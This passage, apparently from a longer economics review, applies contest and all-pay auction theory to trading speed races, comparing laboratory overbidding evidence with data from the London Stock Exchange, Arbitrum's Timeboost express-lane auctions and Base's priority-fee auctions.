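Moving 50 dollars of value from one firm to the other lowers total spending, but doubling one firm's value raises it. In the all-pay auction, doubling one firm's value instead lowers average total spending from 100 dollars to 75, because the weaker firm's average spending falls from 50 to 25 while the stronger firm's stays at 50.

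Drugov and Ryvkin also describe a contest in which an advantage makes the stronger player's effort count for more and the weaker player's count for less. The stronger player's effort then rises by more than the weaker player's falls, so total effort rises. But with their numbers, the weaker player would do better to give up, so the example isn't an equilibrium. The result holds if luck matters twice as much, though a 20 percent advantage then raises total effort by only 1.7 percent.

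An organizer who wants high spending may gain by excluding the strongest contestant, as Baye, Kovenock and de Vries showed in 1993. Suppose three firms value the prize at 300, 100 and 90 dollars. If all three may enter, the third stays out and the other two together spend about 67 dollars on average. If the first firm is excluded, the other two are more evenly matched and together spend 85.50 dollars on average.

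### When racers don't know each other's strength

All of this assumes that each firm knows exactly how much its rival values the prize. *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests* (Kirkegaard, 2010) drops that assumption for an all-pay auction with two bidders. Each bidder knows only its own value and the range from which the other's value comes. The two values follow distributions that have the same shape and start at zero, but the stronger bidder's distribution extends to higher values.

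Suppose each of our two firms values the prize at an amount equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 dollars. Together they spend 33 dollars on average. If the upper limit for one firm rises to 101 dollars, both firms spend more, and the total rises by about 17 cents. If the values are instead known to be 100 dollars each, raising one to 101 lowers total spending by about 50 cents.

When the values are known, the weaker firm already bids up to its full value. It can't profitably bid above that against a stronger rival, so it bids low more often. With private values, the highest bid in the example is 50 dollars, so a firm that values the prize at nearly 100 expects a good profit and can afford to bid more when its rival becomes stronger. If its value is low, it may bid less, but on balance its spending rises.

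Much larger differences can raise spending too. In this example, total spending keeps rising until the stronger firm's upper limit is about 12 times the weaker firm's. It then falls towards 50 dollars, still more than the 33 dollars that equal firms spend. This depends on the firms being very uncertain about each other's values. If both values are almost certainly close to their upper limits, equal firms spend nearly the whole prize, and a very large difference cuts total spending to about half the weaker firm's upper limit.

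Kirkegaard proves that if firms are at all uncertain about each other's values, a small enough difference between the firms raises spending. When they know each other's values almost exactly, though, this probably applies only to tiny differences.

If one firm's upper limit rises by a dollar and the other's falls by a dollar, total spending barely changes. So the increase in the earlier example comes almost entirely from the stronger firm's higher average value, rather than from the gap between the firms. When values are known, however, the same change from 100 and 100 dollars to 101 and 99 lowers total spending by about two dollars.

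## Do people and markets behave as the models predict?

Economists usually test the ratio contest in the laboratory by running a raffle. Each participant gets some money at the start of a round and can spend part of it on tickets. The experimenter sets the prize, the ticket price and the number of players, so the equilibrium follows from the formula. Researchers who study real races have to estimate these values and often can't observe spending.

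### Laboratory raffles

People spend much more than the formula predicts. Across 30 such experiments, the median overspending was 72 percent. If our two trading firms overspent by that much at R = 1, each would pay 43 dollars instead of 25 for an even chance of winning 100, and its expected gain would fall from 25 dollars to 7. Four firms overspending at the same rate would spend 129 dollars in total and lose money on average.

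Modak Chowdhury and Marini (2024) re-analyze these 30 experiments in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*. Earlier analyses of the same data found that overspending, as a percentage of the equilibrium amount, rises with the number of contestants. In equilibrium, each player spends a quarter less when the number of players rises from two to four, but real players evidently cut back by less. Wooyoung Lim, Alexander Matros and Theodore Turocy varied group size in a 2014 experiment and concluded that players' choices are less rational in larger groups.

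People seem to overspend less as they gain experience. In an earlier version of the re-analysis, Marini and Chowdhury (2023) found significantly more overspending in contests that people play only once than in repeated ones. This gives mild support for applying the theory to trading firms, which race many times a day.

The formula also implies that spending is proportional to the prize and doesn't depend on a player's budget. The pooled data contradict the second claim, because overspending first rises and then falls as budgets grow relative to the prize. Kyung Hwan Baik, Subhasish Chowdhury and Abhijit Ramalingam (2020) found the same pattern in a single experiment that varied players' budgets but not the equilibrium. This budget effect makes the value elasticity of spending hard to measure. If an experimenter doubles the prize and leaves budgets alone, budgets halve relative to the prize,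 which can itself change how much people overspend.

Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy (2014) compared linear and convex costs, chosen to give the same equilibrium effort. They also compared a raffle with a rule that divides the prize in proportion to effort. Dividing the prize brought average effort closer to equilibrium and made effort less variable, and adding convex costs strengthened both effects. Convex costs may help because they make large mistakes expensive. But since the design held equilibrium effort constant, it can't show whether spending falls as 1/β when costs become more convex.

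### All-pay auctions and tournaments

In an all-pay auction among equals, total spending should equal the prize on average, however many bidders there are. Jan Potters, Casper de Vries and Frans van Winden (1998) found no general overspending with two bidders, but people overspend when there are more. Douglas Davis and Robert Reilly (1998) observed this with four bidders. Uri Gneezy and Rann Smorodinsky (2006) observed it in groups of four, eight and twelve, and total bids stayed above the value of the prize even after several rounds.

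Average spending can match the model's prediction even when the spread of bids does not. In theory, each of two bidders is equally likely to bid any amount up to the value of the prize. Christiane Ernst and Christian Thöni (2013) found that very low and very high bids were much more common than intermediate ones. They explain this by assuming that people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point. If racers behaved this way, and each increase in speed cost more than the last, their average speed would be lower than the model predicts because the same average spending would be spread more unevenly.

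In an experiment by Wieland Müller and Andrew Schotter (2010), contestants with low ability tended to drop out, while those with high ability worked harder than predicted.

People's behavior has matched the predictions of the additive-noise contest more closely. Bull, Schotter and Weigelt (1987) had pairs of participants each choose a number, at a cost that rose with its square. The computer added a random number to each choice, and the higher total won the larger of two payments. In the main version, the equilibrium choice was 37. The average choice settled close to it, although individual choices varied widely. This supports the condition C′(s) = f(0)·V for average speed when the prize is moderate and costs are convex, but it doesn't show what happens when the prize is so large that racers would have to randomize.

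### Why people overspend

One explanation is that people enjoy winning. Sheremeta (2010) offered participants a contest with a prize of zero, and about 40 percent still paid to take part. For such people, winning is worth more than the cash prize.

Another explanation for overspending is that people make mistakes. If the equilibrium amount is small compared with a player's budget, there is more room to err upwards than downwards, so random errors raise average spending. Players may also overestimate small chances of winning, or they may care about earning more than their rivals and spend more to lower their rivals' chances.

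A trading firm can calculate its profit from thousands of races and cut back if it loses money, which should limit overspending caused by mistakes. Overspending caused by a wish to beat rivals could last longer, particularly if the firm's managers judge themselves by market share.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Standard stock market data include trades and quotes, but not the orders that arrived too late. Aquilina and colleagues obtained a stock exchange's complete message records for 43 trading days in 2015, which include failed attempts. They counted a race when several firms tried almost simultaneously to trade at the same quoted price or to withdraw that quote, and at least one succeeded while another failed.

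Each stock in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had about one race per minute. Races accounted for about 20 percent of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of all wins and losses. The average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change), but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races together cost investors about 0.5 basis points of the value traded, or 50 pence per 10,000 pounds. Eliminating races would lower the market's cost of liquidity, which is what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17 percent. If the estimates hold for stock markets worldwide, about 5 billion dollars a year is at stake.

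That figure is the size of the prize and doesn't directly measure how much firms spend to win it. Capponi and Zhu point out that investments in speed are private information. Failed messages can't be used to measure this spending instead, because traders on an ordinary exchange can send and cancel orders at no charge. Suppose six equal firms compete for the 5 billion dollars. If the fastest always wins, together they spend all of it on average. In a ratio contest with r = 1 and β = 2, they spend about 2.1 billion. The London data show that races occur and who takes part in them, but they are consistent with both predictions.

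### Did faster trading shrink the prize?

Budish and colleagues examined whether faster trading was eliminating price gaps between the index future in Chicago and the matching fund in New York, which would eventually end the race. Between 2005 and 2011, the median duration of a gap fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the median profit per unit traded hardly changed. The number of gaps rose and fell with market volatility and showed no steady decline.

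Firms therefore had to become faster to win about the same profit per gap. This evidence supports the assumption in all three standard models that V does not depend on the racers' speeds. Because volatility changes the total prize from year to year, one could in principle also estimate the value elasticity, but that would require data on what the firms spent on speed in calm and turbulent years.

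### Selling a head start

Blockchains leave a better record of speed races. When traders on Arbitrum and similar networks race by sending duplicates of a transaction, the failed copies stay public, so anyone can count them.

In April 2025, Arbitrum introduced Timeboost, which auctioned the use of an "express lane" for one minute at a time. Traders submitted sealed bids, and the highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. During the winner's minute, the sequencer, the computer that puts transactions in order, delayed everyone else's transactions by 200 milliseconds.

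Capponi and Zhu add such an auction to the ratio contest. A trader without the head start now has to arrive before all the others and beat the auction winner by more than the head start. If the winner sends k copies, each copy arrives at rate λ and the head start is T, this multiplies a loser's chance of success by e^(−k·λ·T). Extra copies are therefore worth less to the losers, so they send fewer. The winner sends more than they do because each of its copies is more likely to arrive in time to use the head start.

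In the earlier example, three traders compete for 90 dollars and pay a fee of one dollar per copy. A head start of 2.5 percent of a single copy's average delay would be substantial there, because the earliest of 60 copies arrives after only 1.7 percent of that delay.

| | Without an auction | With an auction |
|---|---|---|
| Copies sent by the auction winner | – | 24 |
| Copies sent by each other trader | 20 | 8 |
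| Total copies | 60 | 40 |
| Auction payment | – | $44 |
| Platform's total income | $60 | $84 |
| Each trader expects to keep | $10 | $2 |

The auction winner expects 46 dollars before paying for the head start, compared with 2 dollars for a loser. Each trader is therefore willing to bid the difference of 44 dollars, and all three end up with 2. The platform loses 20 dollars in fees but gains 44 from the auction. Capponi and Zhu prove that a head start of any length reduces the number of copies and raises the platform's income. With many traders, selling the same head start to several of them can reduce the number of copies further.

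They also claim that total effort falls under convex costs in general, but they assume that the logarithm of marginal cost is convex. This assumption excludes every cost function c·s^β with β above 1. However, their proof only needs marginal cost to be convex, so it also works when β is at least 2.

### Fewer duplicates and more revenue

Capponi and Zhu test these predictions with daily data from February 17 to June 17, 2025, two months on either side of Timeboost's launch on Arbitrum. They group transactions that have the same sender, recipient, amount and instructions within two seconds, and count all but the first in each group as duplicates. To separate the effect of Timeboost from general market changes, they compare Arbitrum with Base, Optimism, Polygon and Avalanche, which kept their ordering rules. Some of these networks give priority to higher fees, but arrival time breaks ties,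 so traders who pay no priority fee still race.

Relative to the other networks, duplicates on Arbitrum fell by 0.70 standard deviations, measured on a logarithmic scale. Revenue (fees from failed duplicates plus auction payments) rose by 0.73 standard deviations. In an analysis of Arbitrum alone, adjusted for trading volume and Ethereum's fees, duplicates were about 44 percent lower after the launch and revenue was about 2.4 times as high. With further adjustments for Arbitrum's own fees and market volatility, duplicates were 36 percent lower and revenue was 81 percent higher.

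The direction matches the model, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Only one of the five networks adopted Timeboost, so any other change on Arbitrum in the same weeks could distort the result. One of Capponi and Zhu's checks suggests that this happened. When they set the launch date 15 days early, at April 2, the estimated fall in duplicates is only 0.32 standard deviations and no longer statistically significant. They present this as a placebo test, but the period after April 2 includes every day Timeboost was running, so a simple drop at the actual launch would still have produced an estimate of about 0.56.

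Together, the two estimates imply that duplicates on Arbitrum were about 0.6 standard deviations above their usual level in the 15 days before the launch. Compared with the quieter weeks before that, duplicates fell by about 0.54 standard deviations instead of 0.70.

Capponi and Zhu tested whether a head start reduces racing, and their evidence favors the prediction that it does. They didn't test the formula for the number of copies, because they couldn't observe the value of each opportunity or the number of traders chasing it. They also couldn't see whether firms spent less on fast connections.

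### A year of Timeboost

Messias and Ferreira Torres (2025), in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization*, judge Timeboost much less favorably. Their data run to April 2026 and cover 494,608 auctions and 48.5 million express-lane transactions. About 30 percent of these transactions failed, and they conclude that Timeboost moved spam into the express lane instead of eliminating it.

That is roughly what Capponi and Zhu's model predicts. In the example, the auction winner sends three times as many copies as each of its rivals. On Arbitrum as a whole, the failure rate fell from 13.8 percent before the launch to 12.6 percent after it, and among ordinary transactions outside the lane it fell to about 11.8 percent. This comparison has no control group and counts every failed transaction, whatever the cause, so it can't confirm or refute the larger drop in duplicates.

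The auctions fit the model less well. The model's traders are identical, so they should win equally often and submit equal bids. But two trading firms, Wintermute and Selini Capital, and a resale service called Kairos won 99.74 percent of the auctions. An auction attracted 2.4 bids on average, and in half of the auctions the winning bid was at least 1.6 times the second-highest. The lane was evidently worth more to some bidders than to others, or they estimated its value very differently. Together, the three winners paid about 2,390 ether, Ethereum's currency, for the lane, which was 43 percent of the roughly 5,580 ether in measured arbitrage profits that they and their customers made there.

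Competition then weakened. *When Ahead-of-Time Allocation Fails* describes how selling ordering rights in advance can concentrate them among the firms that expect to profit most, and those firms can later resell them. In February 2026, Wintermute and Selini began buying access through Kairos, which charged per transaction instead of per minute. Kairos won about 91 percent of auctions from then on. The average price of a minute fell from between about $10 and $30 to $5.65. The revenue gain that Capponi and Zhu measured therefore didn't last at its original level, but their data end eight months before this change and don't show the drop.

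Resale also made some failed attempts cheaper. Messias and Ferreira Torres examined a block in which Kairos submitted six transactions. The first two succeeded and paid Kairos, while the other four failed and paid it nothing. When they replayed the transactions separately, all six succeeded, so the failures probably came from customers competing for the same opportunity. Kairos had the highest failure rate of the main auction winners, at 41 percent.

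Offchain Labs (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP* proposed replacing Timeboost with auctions for individual transactions, held every 125 milliseconds. Offchain Labs attributes the small number of bidders to the effort needed to build special bidding tools. One trader replied that the real problem was Wintermute's capital. A firm that can carry out more trades in a minute can always pay more for that minute, so smaller bidders do best to give up. Similarly, weaker racers in the all-pay model often stay out.

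In the same discussion, an adviser to Arbitrum's governing body reported that Timeboost captured 1.74 percent of the revenue from arbitrage between exchanges on Arbitrum, compared with 7.34 percent for Base and 28.83 percent for Ethereum. According to Arbitrum's *Upgrade notice for ArbOS 61* (2026), the new auctions have been running since September 23, 2026. The highest bid in each round now goes first, and arrival time only breaks ties.

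### Shorter auctions on Base

Base already used auctions of this kind, and in July 2025 it went from one auction every two seconds to one every 200 milliseconds. *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition* compares June with August for 3,032 addresses belonging to arbitrage traders and 8,053 similarly active addresses that didn't compete for priority.

Relative to the second group, the traders' priority fees fell by 0.187 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of computation, or 59 percent of their June level. The gap between the groups had been stable in June, which supports attributing the fall to the new schedule. But the researchers had picked traders who bid high, and unusually high bids tend to fall back anyway. When they selected the groups using June data alone, the estimated fall was 0.120 gwei. Later behavior could not have influenced that selection, but the fall could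 still reflect a natural decline from high June bids.

The study's theory attributes lower fees to smaller prizes. Prices typically drift in proportion to the square root of elapsed time, and the arbitrage profit grows with the square of the price change, so the profit from drift is proportional to the length of the auction. Sudden price jumps add profit that doesn't depend on the length.

The winning fees roughly fit this account. When only one trader went after an opportunity, the average fee was 0.177 gwei in June and 0.164 in August. Between those months, the premium that winners paid above this level fell by about 69 percent when two traders competed, and by about 89 percent when four or five did. If the contested part of the prize fell by 90 percent, the elasticity of the premium with respect to the prize was about 0.5 with two traders and about 1 with four or five. An elasticity of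 1 matches the prediction that bids are proportional to the prize. But the study didn't measure the prizes directly, and opportunities that attract more traders also tend to be more valuable, so the effects of competition and value are hard to separate.

Most opportunities weren't contests. In August, 78 percent of opportunities attracted only one of the active traders in the sample. When traders did compete, losers paid part of their bids, as if they had received a partial refund. The median loser paid 15 percent as much as the winner.

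Lower fees don't necessarily mean that traders spent less overall. A delay of a few milliseconds takes up ten times as much of a 200-millisecond auction as of a two-second one, so speed may have become more valuable. In at most 6.6 percent of contested opportunities, a trader with a higher bid lost to one who had arrived earlier. These opportunities accounted for at most 2.7 percent of the winning fees, so price still decided who won most of the money at stake. Blockchains don't record spending on connections, so the study can't show how it changed. The failure rate on Base rose from 7.8 to 11.4 percent between the two months, but the new schedule may not be the cause, because failures among the traders were already following a different trend in June.

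### What failed transactions reveal

In the ratio contest, halving the fee for a failed copy doubles the number of copies and leaves total spending unchanged. An upgrade to Ethereum in March 2024 came close to testing the prediction about the number of copies. It cut the cost of a transaction on many connected networks from between 50 cents and a dollar to less than one cent. *First-Spammed, First-Served* (Gogol, Schneider and Tessone, 2025) found that failure rates on Arbitrum, Base, Optimism, Unichain and ZKsync rose from about 5 percent to between 10 and 20 percent, while Ethereum's own rate remained about 1 percent.

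They also found that traders often prefer sending extra copies of a transaction to bidding more. More than half of the failed transactions on Arbitrum and Optimism offered no priority fee. Bidding is less reliable on networks that produce at least one block per second, because a high bid can arrive just after a lower one has won.

*Blockspace Under Pressure* measures speculative transactions by the computation they use. On Base, that computation rose 184-fold between the upgrade and June 2025, while other activity rose 11-fold. If total spending had stayed the same, a fall in fees from 50 cents to one cent would have produced a 50-fold increase. However, Base also expanded its capacity, and growing trade created more opportunities, so we can't tell from these figures whether total spending was independent of the fee.

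Later changes on Base are consistent with this. In the 30 days after Base reduced its capacity target in June 2025, speculative use fell by 34 percent and other use by 24 percent. When Base raised its minimum fee in steps between October 2025 and February 2026, speculative use fell by 28 percent, though other causes may have contributed.

Failure rates are an unreliable measure of racing. According to *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (2025), most failed transactions on Base and Optimism come from bots that rush to buy newly listed tokens, not from failed arbitrage. Arbitrage bots use much of the computation on these networks but account for a much smaller share of failures, partly because a speculative transaction that finds no opportunity can end without failing. Failures are more closely linked to arbitrage on Arbitrum, where Gogol and colleagues found that more than half of failed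 trades involved a single pair of long-established currencies, which new listings can't explain.

There is less evidence on refunds. Chen Cohen and Tal Shavit tested them in laboratory contests in 2012, but they refunded winners, which changes incentives differently from refunding losers. Unichain has tried revert protection, which works like a full refund for losers. Gogol and colleagues report that Unichain's failure rate dropped to almost zero while this protection was active. But the protection removes failed attempts from the record, so traders may have tried just as often as before or, as the theory of refunds predicts, more often. Researchers would need the sequencer's log of rejected attempts to find out.
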